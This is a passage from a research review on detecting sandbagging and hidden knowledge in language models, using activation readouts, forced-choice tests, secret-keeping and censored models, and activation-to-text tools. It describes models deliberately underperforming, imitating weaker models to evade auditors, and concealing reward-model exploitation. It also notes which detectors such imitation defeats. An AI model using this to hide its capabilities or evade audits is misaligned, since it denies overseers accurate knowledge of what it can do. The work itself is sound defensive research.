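A model that knew nothing and always answered D would score 23.7% on these questions, not 25%, because D was the correct answer less often than any other letter. Gan and colleagues show that if a model's choices don't depend on which option is correct, its expected score lies between the shares of the rarest and the most common correct letter. Even when each letter is correct equally often, a score has to be well below the expected one to count as evidence of hidden knowledge. Claude's 22.4% is below 23.7%, but a model could easily get that score by guessing.

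These results show that Cacioli's failure to find below-chance scores depended on the models and instructions used, but not that the test would catch a model trying to hide its knowledge. Claude and Gemini fell below chance because they scored far lower than they were asked to. A model that normally scores 97% and is asked for 40% of that should get about 39% right, which is above chance, so this test would not detect it.

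### Plausible ignorance

A prompt can also produce a low score that looks more natural. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, it got 32% right instead of its usual 97%. That score is above chance, and the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, so neither a forced choice test nor a check on answer position would have detected the change. But telling it to imitate a weak model left its score at about 98%.

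A model that spreads its answers evenly across the letters can still be an imperfect imitation of a real beginner, who gets easy questions right and makes typical mistakes on hard ones. Researchers who use language models to simulate students have found this pattern difficult to reproduce. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things when given the role of a less knowledgeable person. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) also notes that evaluations have found limited resemblance between students simulated by prompting and real ones, and attributes the difficulty to the model having to suppress what it knows.

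Training gives better control over the score. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of a smaller Qwen model, then strengthened or weakened the effect of that training to reach a chosen score. For targets of 80% and 60% of the model's normal score, its actual score was within 1.9 percentage points of the target on average.

The trained model had about the same overall accuracy as the smaller model but made different mistakes. It solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the smaller model, and got more of the easy ones wrong. It also answered D 46% of the time, whereas the smaller model never gave any letter more than about 28% of the time. When the researchers made the effect much stronger, up to 97% of the model's new errors were D and its score levelled off at 23.7%, the share of questions where D was correct. Two Llama models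 trained the same way settled on A. None of the three models fell meaningfully below chance, so a forced choice test would not have detected them, but counting how often they gave each letter would have.

The sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors were harder to spot. The red team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter one, in one case by matching the probabilities that the smaller model gave each possible next token. When the auditors could not train the models, they concluded that this was the only one of the five they could confidently recommend for deployment. The imitation also carried over to tasks not used in training. A model that copies a weaker one this closely should score below chance only where the weaker one does, so a forced choice test is unlikely to detect it.

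An examiner could instead look for an implausible mix of successes and failures. If a model fails questions that most models find easy but passes ones they find hard, the pattern is suspicious even if the total score looks normal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a statistical test, with a threshold that would flag 10% of ordinary models. The test detected at least 80% of cases in which a prompt changed a model's behaviour only on one category of question or after a trigger phrase. When the prompt changed behaviour on every question, the test detected only 35%. But it was tested on refusals of harmful requests, with prompts that made models more cautious, so its accuracy on models hiding factual knowledge could be quite different.

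## Reading recognition from a model's activations

A model that closely imitates a weaker one can go undetected in a forced choice test, but an examiner who can read the model's activations doesn't have to rely on its answers. Dingeto built a concealed information test that uses activations, called Probe of Internal Recognition. The examiner shows the model a multiple-choice question and infers from the activations which option the model treats as correct, whatever answer it then gives.

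### From activations to a recognised answer

The examiner gives the model a question with all its options. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The examiner records the list for the last token of each option after one chosen layer.

The position matters because these models process text from left to right, so the model hasn't processed the whole option until its last token. In one of Dingeto's comparisons, reading the activations at the last token identified the concealed answer 85% of the time, compared with 79% when averaging over all of the option's tokens and 53% when reading the first token.

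A question with four options therefore produces four lists of numbers. To find out how the correct option's list tends to differ from the others, the examiner uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, the examiner subtracts the decoys' average activation from the correct option's activation, then averages these differences over all the questions:

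$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \left( x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j} \right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of known questions, $k$ is the number of options, $x_{q,j}$ is the activation for option $j$ of question $q$, and $c$ is the correct option. The subtraction cancels anything that all the options share, such as the subject of the question. The result, $w$, is a direction in activation space that serves as the readout.

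For a new question, the examiner scores each option by how far its activation points in that direction:

$$r_j = \langle x_j, w \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that the examiner multiplies each number in $x_j$ by the matching number in $w$ and adds the products. The option with the highest score is the recognised answer.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the examiner calibrates on two known questions. On the first, the correct option's activation is (5, 2) and the decoys average (2, 2), a difference of (3, 0). On the second, the corresponding values are (4, 5) and (3, 4), a difference of (1, 1). The average difference is $w$ = (2, 0.5).

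The examiner then tells the model to hide what it knows and asks for the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney".

| Option | Activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Sydney | (3, 2) | 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 | 7 |
| Canberra | (5, 2) | 2 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 | 11 |
| Melbourne | (2, 4) | 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 | 6 |
| Perth | (1, 6) | 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 | 5 |

Canberra scores highest, so it is the recognised answer. To flag a possible concealment, Dingeto compares its score with the score of the option the model actually gave, $\hat{y}$:

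$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

In this example $D$ is 11 − 7 = 4. If the model had answered "Canberra", $D$ would be zero. If it had no knowledge of Australia, the four scores might be 7.1, 7.0, 6.8 and 6.7, and $D$ could not exceed 0.4 whichever city it named. A large $D$ means that one option stands out and the model gave a different one. The examiner doesn't need to know the correct answer to calculate $D$.

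In practice, the examiner also has to choose a layer, which Dingeto did by testing each one on questions not used to calculate $w$. In some models, a few of the numbers in each activation are so large that they dominate the sum, so Dingeto rescaled every number using its usual average and spread. This raised the readout's accuracy on a Gemma 3 model from 39% to 74%.

### Results on models that conceal

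Dingeto told eight open models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The readout identified the concealed answer on 70% to 87% of questions, depending on the model. That was 40 to 54 percentage points above each model's baseline for unknown items, which ranged from 28% to 40%.

Prompted concealment is the easy case. Dingeto also tested four versions of Gemma 2 9B that other kinds of intervention had taught to conceal:

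| How the model came to conceal | Concealed answer identified | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 85% | 30% |
| Training to imitate a weaker model unless a trigger is present | 63% | 34% |
| Password lock | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |

Other researchers had made the last two models. Circuit breaking is further training that pushes a model's activations away from their usual values, so it is a little surprising that the readout still worked.

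In all four, a prompt, password or trigger could bring the correct answers back, and Dingeto takes this as evidence that the models still had the knowledge. This partly answers the objection from Cooney and colleagues that a model trained to lie may no longer hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about. It shows that the models could still give the correct answers, but not that they still believed them.

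The readout did worst on the model that imitates a weaker one, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 74%. That is well above the baseline but well below the other three results. This result matters most for an auditor, because Taylor and colleagues found that a sandbagger can avoid detection from its outputs by copying an ordinary model's behaviour. On all the questions the imitator knew, including those it answered correctly, the readout reached 81%.

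All of these results have two limits. The readout fell to about the unknown-item baseline when Dingeto used unlearning to remove the knowledge, and a model trained to evade the readout could defeat it.

Dingeto's models are also small by current standards. Cooney and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about larger ones. They tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. But those models were prompted to lie, and the detectors were designed to detect lies rather than recognised answers.

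### Which layer to read

In Gemma 2 9B, recognition was at the baseline in the early layers, rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline near the output. An examiner who looked only at the last few layers could conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) offers a possible explanation, proposing that early layers represent the intention to sandbag and a later layer then determines the answer.

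The layer that works best for one kind of question may work poorly for another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained readouts to tell true statements from false ones at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the readout was almost perfect from layer 4. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements that required counting several cities, it became accurate only in much later layers.

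Success in the early layers was also misleading. Between layers 4 and 10, the readout trained on simple statements about cities got negated ones almost exactly backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers it handled both kinds. Poulis and colleagues conclude that readouts from early layers may pick up surface features of a sentence. High accuracy on the calibration questions therefore doesn't prove that the examiner has chosen a good layer, and the examiner should test that layer on questions of a different form.

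### Could the readout be reading the answer itself?

A model's activations also contain information about the answer it is about to give. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one readout to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second readout was more accurate, often scoring above 90%.

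When a question has only two options, a readout can score well without detecting what the model knows. If the model is lying, the correct option is always the one it doesn't choose, so the readout can detect the model's choice and reverse it. Dingeto's two-option readout, trained on a concealing model, was right 98.5% of the time, but it could have achieved this by reversing the model's choice.

Each readout was fitted on questions the model answered honestly and tested on questions where it was concealing what it knew. A readout that only tracks the model's choice fails this test, because the model chooses the right answer in the first set and a wrong one in the second. The two-option readout fell to chance, but the readout based on comparing options stayed above it.

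Using four options also helps, because an examiner who knew which wrong option the model would choose, and ruled it out, would still have to guess among the other three and would be right a third of the time. The eight models' scores of 70% to 87% are far above that. The readout also did not pick the model's wrong answer as the recognised one in any of the eight models.

### Pushing the model along the direction

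A readout can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the direction $w$, Dingeto took questions whose answers the model knew and added a multiple of $w$ to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option. If the model uses $w$ to decide which option is correct, this should make it more likely to choose the wrong option.

Gemma 2 9B chose the boosted option only 18.9% of the time (95% confidence interval: 12.6% to 27.4%), and larger boosts had larger effects. Boosting the option along random directions of matching size led the model to choose it 0.5% of the time, averaged over 150 such directions. In the same experiment, a second model, Phi-4, chose the boosted option 12.2% of the time.

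At the same tokens, Dingeto also added the direction that makes the model more likely to output the option's letter. This never changed the answer to the boosted option. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the first experiment didn't work simply by making the model more likely to output "B". The control is narrow, though, because a direction that makes the model output "B" when it is about to answer may have no effect while it is still reading the options.

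The 18.9% figure shows that the direction has some influence on the answer. In about four cases out of five, the model still did not choose the boosted option, so either it also relies on other information or the boost only roughly reproduces the real signal. Dingeto also tried removing the direction and could not establish that it is necessary.

Other evidence suggests that directions like this may carry only a small part of the decision. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and a readout of truth from their activations shifted the same way. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%.

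This is only a minor problem for detection, because a signal can be useful without causing the answers, as a thief's sweating is to an examiner. The shift in the readout that Ghosh found is more worrying. If playing a medieval scholar makes false statements look truer inside the model, playing an ignorant student could make a decoy look more correct.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports less movement. It tested 15 historical characters and types, such as Darwin in 1882, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". Prompting a model to play these characters changed what it said but had little effect on the readout. Even training the model further on a character's answers moved beliefs like the aether by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

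The two studies used different prompts and measured the shift differently, so it is hard to say which is the better guide. An examiner who suspects role-play can test for it directly by asking the model to play an ignorant character while answering harmless questions it has already answered correctly.

### Comparison with detectors that see only the outputs

Reading activations requires access that outside auditors usually don't have, so it should detect something that the model's outputs don't reveal. Dingeto tested this on the harder and more useful task of separating two kinds of wrong answer, those to questions the model knew and those to questions it didn't. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a concealed answer gets a higher score than an ignorant one:

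| Model | Text of the question and options | Outputs | Activations | Outputs and activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained with a trigger | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

The activations worked better than the outputs on the first two models and about equally well on the third. In the two cases where Dingeto combined them, the combination worked best. The rows aren't comparable, because the first model answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU and the others answered WMDP questions. Dingeto's detector also combined several layers for the WMDP questions.

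On the WMDP questions, a detector given only the text did better than chance. It couldn't detect concealment, so the text of the questions these models knew must have differed in some way from the text of those they didn't. The same difference could account for part of the other detectors' success.

An AUROC of 0.718 is modest. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8, slightly below the average for heart rate in laboratory tests on people. With a cut-off that flags 5% of answers given in ignorance, the detector would miss about four in five answers that conceal knowledge. A verdict on any single answer would therefore be unreliable, though an auditor can ask a model far more questions than a detective can ask a suspect.

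The readout could still identify the right answer in the same model more than 80% of the time because finding the most highly rated option is easier than deciding whether it stands out enough to count as knowledge. Some option always scores highest, even when the model knows nothing. The labels may also contribute to the difference, since Dingeto's strict definition of knowing counts a model as ignorant if it gets only three of the four rotated orders right, even though it probably has some idea of the answer.

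Detection from outputs worked well on the password-locked and circuit-broken models because those models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. If a model gives option B a probability of 40% and spreads the rest over the other three options, the shape of that distribution can reveal the concealment. But if the model gives B 99%, the output looks like an ordinary honest answer.

Dingeto prompted Gemma 2 9B to conceal what it knew and sorted its wrong answers by confidence. The output-only detector used the highest probability, the gap between the top options, and how spread out the probabilities were. Its AUROC was 0.99 for the most hesitant answers and 0.68 for the most confident. The detector based on activations stayed near 0.95 at all confidence levels.

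In this experiment, the AUROC of 0.95 came from a comparison with honest answers to the same questions. $D$ is zero when a model gives the answer it recognises, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. The result shows that the readout still works when the model sounds sure of itself, but the table suggests that it can't separate concealment from ignorance with an AUROC that high.

The output-only detector could also have been stronger. Its three features describe the shape of the distribution but not which options receive the probability. If a model answers "Sydney" but regularly ranks "Canberra" second, an examiner can learn something from the ranking without seeing any activations.

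Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that rankings of this kind can contain most of the information a readout finds. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A readout of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

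The knowledge that seems hidden here also appeared in the model's output probabilities, which were higher for "yes" when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by how much more likely the model was to answer "yes" than "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887. The model's bias towards "yes" was so strong that it still gave that answer every time. Moving a single threshold to correct the bias raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the readout improved on the output probabilities by only 0.008.

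None of these models was trying to conceal anything, so the result may not carry over to sandbagging. A model that follows an instruction to hide an answer might push the answer's probability down to the level of the decoys. Villuri and colleagues compare the output probabilities with a readout from the activations to diagnose the problem. If the output probabilities rank the options well, the problem is a biased threshold. If they are near chance but the readout does well, the information is inside the model but isn't reaching the output. If both are near chance, the readout hasn't found the information either.

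An examiner with full access to a model should test both its output probabilities and its activations. Reading activations is justified by the cases in which the readout favours the correct option but the output probabilities don't.

### How much help the test still needs

Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it uses the decoys for comparison, so it needs neither a separate model known to be honest nor statements labelled true or false. This is an advantage, since Taylor and colleagues report that their auditors, who also tried readouts, had difficulty choosing what to compare a suspicious model with.

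The method still requires questions with known answers, and the model has to give those answers. Dingeto could easily get them in the experiments by removing the concealing prompt or supplying the trigger. An auditor who suspects a hidden trigger doesn't know what it is, so can't supply it.

Two of Dingeto's findings make this requirement easier to meet. Ten known questions were enough to identify 82% of concealed answers in Gemma 2 9B, and using up to 160 brought no improvement. The direction also transferred between subjects. A direction calculated from MMLU questions picked the right option on WMDP 80% of the time, and one calculated from WMDP did so on MMLU 82% of the time. Both figures were within five percentage points of the accuracy of a direction calculated from the same set of questions. An auditor could therefore calibrate on law or history, where a model has less reason to hide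 anything, and then ask about viruses.

A variant of the method finds the direction without any labels. The examiner subtracts each question's average activation from its options' activations, then finds the direction in which the remaining differences are largest (the first principal component). On MMLU, this variant was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary version. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, it was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 85.4%.

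But the largest difference between options may have nothing to do with correctness. Dingeto used correct answers to choose which component to keep. The examiner also needs some way to tell which end of the component corresponds to "correct". The variant greatly reduces the need for labels but doesn't eliminate it.

Flagging concealment with $D$ also requires an earlier version of the model. Dingeto calculates the direction from the version before the suspect training, so that the suspect model cannot influence it. On the model trained with a trigger, this direction identified 82% of concealed answers, compared with 85% for a direction calculated from the trained model itself.

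Comparing a model with an earlier version can give badly misleading results. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail maths problems when the prompt mentioned an audit. A readout perfectly separated these models from the original, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from models that had received harmless further training, because it had learned to detect the training rather than the sandbagging.

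Soopal and colleagues then trained readouts to tell sandbagging models from harmlessly trained ones. The readouts worked within a single pair of models but usually failed on new pairs. They had decided in advance that a readout should have an AUROC of at least 0.9 and flag no more than 10% of harmless examples, and the readouts met that standard in only one of five tests on a new pair.

Dingeto's detector is less exposed to this problem because it compares options within one model. If further training shifts the activations of all four options by the same amount, all four scores change equally and $D$ stays the same. But training can also stretch or rotate the activations, and then $D$ changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured such a rotation in Llama 3.3 70B after training that made the model broadly misaligned. The cosine similarity between the truth directions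 before and after was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The old direction still detected the changes in that model, so a rotation of this size doesn't necessarily ruin a readout. A developer can check whether the detector still works after training by running it on a copy of the model that has had a similar amount of harmless training.

Ordinary mistakes also cause false alarms. Park and colleagues compared their readout of the correct answer with the answers of two honest models. On science and maths questions from MMLU, the readout and the models agreed about 90% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, they agreed only 62% of the time, and the readout was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models. A detector that looks for such disagreement could flag many honest answers as concealment. It should work better on questions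 like those in MMLU. An examiner can check this by measuring how often the honest version of a model triggers the detector.

### Recognition or general correctness

A thief responds to the envelope because he stole it. Dingeto's readout may be detecting something more general, because the same direction works for history, biology and cybersecurity and so can't represent any particular fact. The direction, which Dingeto describes as "a single model-level correct-option direction", seems to separate options that correctly answer the question from options that don't.

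In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the activations of Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model knows a person, film, city or song. A "known" direction becomes active for the basketball player LeBron James, and an "unknown" direction becomes active for "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The clearest directions were in the middle layers. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent details about Wilson Brown.

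Ferrando and colleagues' directions are closer to the everyday meaning of recognition, but they would be little use in a concealed information test. A model is familiar with all of Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, just as a thief is familiar with envelopes and staplers. The examiner wants to detect the link between one of the cities and the question.

Telling a remembered answer from a deduced one is harder. Poulis and colleagues trained readouts that could distinguish correct from incorrect sums, and a model presumably calculates sums rather than remembering them. If Dingeto's direction behaves similarly, an option could stand out because the model has ruled out the others.

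An item could also stand out for reasons that have little to do with the model being tested. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in activations into a public part, which any model could extract from the question, and a private part, such as whether this model retrieved the fact. It tests for the difference by training a readout on one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If this works as well as a readout trained on the second model's own activations, the readout is using public information about the question.

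An examiner can adapt this control by giving the same options to a second model that lacks the knowledge and fitting a readout to its activations. Dingeto's unknown-item baseline is a partial control, since it shows that the correct option rarely stands out when the model can't answer. But the questions a model can answer may also be easier, with correct options that any competent model would rate as plausible. A second model would help to distinguish recognition from plausibility.

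These distinctions matter most to a developer checking whether a model has retained a particular document. For that purpose, the question about the invented bridge is better than any question in WMDP, because a model couldn't infer the drainpipe from engineering knowledge. If the readout picks out the critical items in a set of such questions far more often in the tested model than in a model that never saw the report, the tested model has retained information from the report.

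## Searching for a hidden fact the examiner does not know

When detectives are looking for a missing weapon, Japanese examiners sometimes use a searching test, a concealed information test in which the examiner does not know which item is the true one. As Matsuda and colleagues describe it, the examiner asks whether the suspect abandoned the weapon in area A, area B, and so on up to area E, and compares the suspect's bodily responses. If the suspect reacts differently to area A, the police search there, and finding the weapon would confirm the result.

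If the suspect reacts to all five areas alike, the examiner can't conclude that he doesn't know where the weapon is, because he may have thrown it into a lake outside all of them. Uniform reactions mean only that he recognised none of the listed items. An ordinary test doesn't have this problem, because the critical item is always on the list.

A strong response is also harder to interpret. One area always produces the strongest response, even in someone who knows nothing about the weapon, so the examiner has to look for a response that stands out clearly or keeps recurring. Suppose the examiner goes through the list five times, and an innocent suspect's strongest reaction falls on a random area each time. The chance that it falls on one particular area all five times is 1 in 3,125, but the chance that it falls on any single area all five times is 1 in 625. A suspect may also react to area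 C every time just because they live there.

In 2012, Ben-Shakhar found no research on the accuracy of the searching test as Japanese police use it. The evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know the answer and check whether an examiner could have found it.

### Experiments with mock plots

Meijer and colleagues told 12 people the details of a planned terrorist attack and averaged their skin responses. The averages pointed to the correct answer on all three questions. But all 12 people knew the plan, whereas a group of real suspects would probably include some innocent people.

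Meixner and Rosenfeld measured the P300, a brain response, in people who had planned a mock terrorist attack and also in people who knew nothing about it. The researchers analysed the results as if they didn't know the critical items, comparing each person's largest average response with that person's second largest. Ben-Shakhar reports that this detected 10 of the 12 planners with no false positives (an AUROC of 0.979), but identified only 21 of the 36 details of their plots (58%). The test was much better at detecting that someone knew about a plot than at identifying the details, which the police would need to stop it.

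Pooling several suspects' responses can help, because people who know the answer tend to react to the same item while the others react to different ones. Here is an invented example with four suspects, where each number is a response relative to that suspect's own average:

| | Area A | Area B | Area C | Area D | Area E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspect 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
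| Suspect 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Suspect 3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Suspect 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Only one suspect reacted most to area B, but B has the highest average reaction. The examiner can then treat B as the critical item and compare how strongly each suspect reacted to it. Suspects 1 and 2 reacted much more than the other two, so they are more likely to know where the weapon is.

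Breska and colleagues tried this on data from three published experiments, pretending not to know the critical items. In most cases they identified all of these items, and they could then tell knowledgeable people from the rest almost as well as an ordinary test does. A second method, which looks for a pattern of responses that many pairs of suspects share, performed similarly. Both methods need at least two knowledgeable people in the group, and preferably five or more, so they cannot detect someone who acted alone. They would also pick up anything else the suspects have in common, such as having read a newspaper report that the weapon was probably in area D.

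Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) did not use a list of options in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*. They asked 81 people to imagine belonging to a terrorist organisation and to memorise a map of a road from Kabul to Islamabad. About half of the maps showed where the organisation was going to plant a bomb. To keep participants with the other maps from guessing the place, the researchers first asked 30 students where a bomb was most likely to be, then chose a recognisable spot that was not a likely one. Each participant later watched a dot travel along the road four times, for 110 seconds each time, while sensors recorded their skin conductance and breathing.

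As the dot passed the bomb, the informed participants sweated more and breathed less than the others. If investigators had searched the quarter of the road around the point where an informed person's skin conductance peaked on the first run, they would have found the bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The effects were smaller than in ordinary tests. The largest difference between the groups was a *d* of 0.71 to 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.62 to 0.71 for breathing, depending on how many runs the researchers averaged. Even these figures overstate the effect, because each is the highest value at any moment of a long recording. Wolsink and colleagues made some decisions about the analysis after looking at the data, and they say the study needs replicating. Their test can't yet show whether a particular person knows about a bomb. They suggest adding a second road without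 a bomb for comparison.

A long list of possible items makes a searching test slow. Lukács, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *A filtering response time concealed information test*, first gave 260 people a conventional reaction-time test with ten items. They used the data to design a version that drops an item during the test once the person's responses make it unlikely to be the hidden one. With another 260 people, this version cut the average time from about 17 minutes to about 7 and identified the hidden item at least as well. Any such filter risks discarding the true item if the person responds to it quickly early on.

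### Models trained to keep a secret

An auditor may suspect that a language model is hiding something without having any list of possibilities. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of model to study this problem, including the two described earlier that hide a word and the user's gender:

| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") | Gives hints about the word | Name the word in one guess |
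| A hidden instruction, such as to reply in Polish | Obeys it without revealing it | Describe it, with five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that suits a woman or a man | Choose between two answers |

The hidden instruction was in the prompt, in an encoding that looked like random letters and digits. The auditor was another language model, always smaller than the one it investigated, and the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. They measured how much each method improved its guesses.

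When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods were to begin the model's reply for it, as with "My secret is:", or to have it continue the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the hidden instruction and the user's gender, although guessing alone would get the gender right half the time. In preliminary tests on the gender model, success rates ranged from 45% to 88% across ten ways of beginning the reply, so an auditor who tries one wording and fails has learned little.

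Nearly every method did badly at finding the forbidden word. The training had strongly suppressed that English word, and the methods succeeded more often when the researchers asked for it in another language. Adding random noise to the activations, sampling less predictable answers, and showing the model many examples of an assistant revealing secrets helped little with any of the three models.

Methods that read activations helped the auditor with the instruction and the gender, but less than the best text-based methods did. One of them, the logit lens, converts the activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict if that layer were the last. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that researchers can label. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that these methods often fail because a model can refuse a question without retrieving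 the secret. A recognition test may do better because it shows the model the secret among decoys, as the examiner shows a thief the envelope.

The researchers also ran the activation methods on the original models, before the secret training. For two of the secrets, this did not help the auditor, so the useful information must have come from that training. The exception was the hidden instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

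Artificial secrets can make a method look better than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models on little besides the secret. This left unusually strong traces of the secret in the activations, so the activation methods worked unrealistically well on the forbidden word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and the advantage largely disappeared.

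### Models that withhold censored facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used existing models rather than ones built for such an experiment. The models' Chinese developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these subjects, the models often refuse or say something false, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge.

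The researchers generated 960 questions and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. To make a list of true answers, they asked an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared in at least three responses, and had a different model check them. This gave more than 1,500 facts. For example, the facts for a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests included candles and the image of "Tank Man".

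The biggest improvement was in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, it normally revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after further training on honest answers about other subjects. The training examples did not contain the censored facts, so the model must already have contained them.

Giving the model a text to continue, or putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, also worked well. Both methods also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. They may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Examples of ordinary conversation in the prompt also made the answers more truthful, and so did further training on one set of ordinary conversations. If so, the methods might fail on a model with more robust training.

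Results from the models trained to keep secrets did not always carry over to the censored models. Having the model write the user's next message had been among the best methods for Cywiński and colleagues, but it made the censored models less honest than they were by default. The researchers learned little from sparse autoencoders that they couldn't have read in the text itself.

None of the methods eliminated false statements. Casademunt and colleagues could count the true ones because they had a list of facts, but an auditor searching for an unknown secret would have to decide which statements to believe. The models themselves could help. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, the model judged almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. This is a kind of recognition test that doesn't require access to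 activations, but a model that is deliberately hiding something could also lie about whether the answer is accurate.

### Turning activations into text

The logit lens gives an auditor single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that writes whole paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average squared error between the two:

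$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]$$

The text is the only link between the two models, so if it leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor. The researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries, because otherwise the first one writes nonsense. The finished models' reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

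This training rewards descriptions that are useful for reconstruction, whether or not they are true. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong king may still help the second model reconstruct the activation closely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model had read, but had no such check on claims about what the model was thinking.

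The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

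The tool has also helped uncover information that a model was concealing. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that they gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent could discover this explanation without seeing the training data, using only conversation with the model and the activation descriptions. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found activation descriptions that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed the link between chocolate and recipes but not the reason for it.

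The tool's findings depended on which layer the activations came from. Descriptions of activations just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the one under study, so it may also contain the secret, and some of what it writes could come from its own weights instead of the activation it is describing. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the secret, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the model under study was processing at that moment.

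The single-word tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for the J++ lens, which lists concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens identified intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

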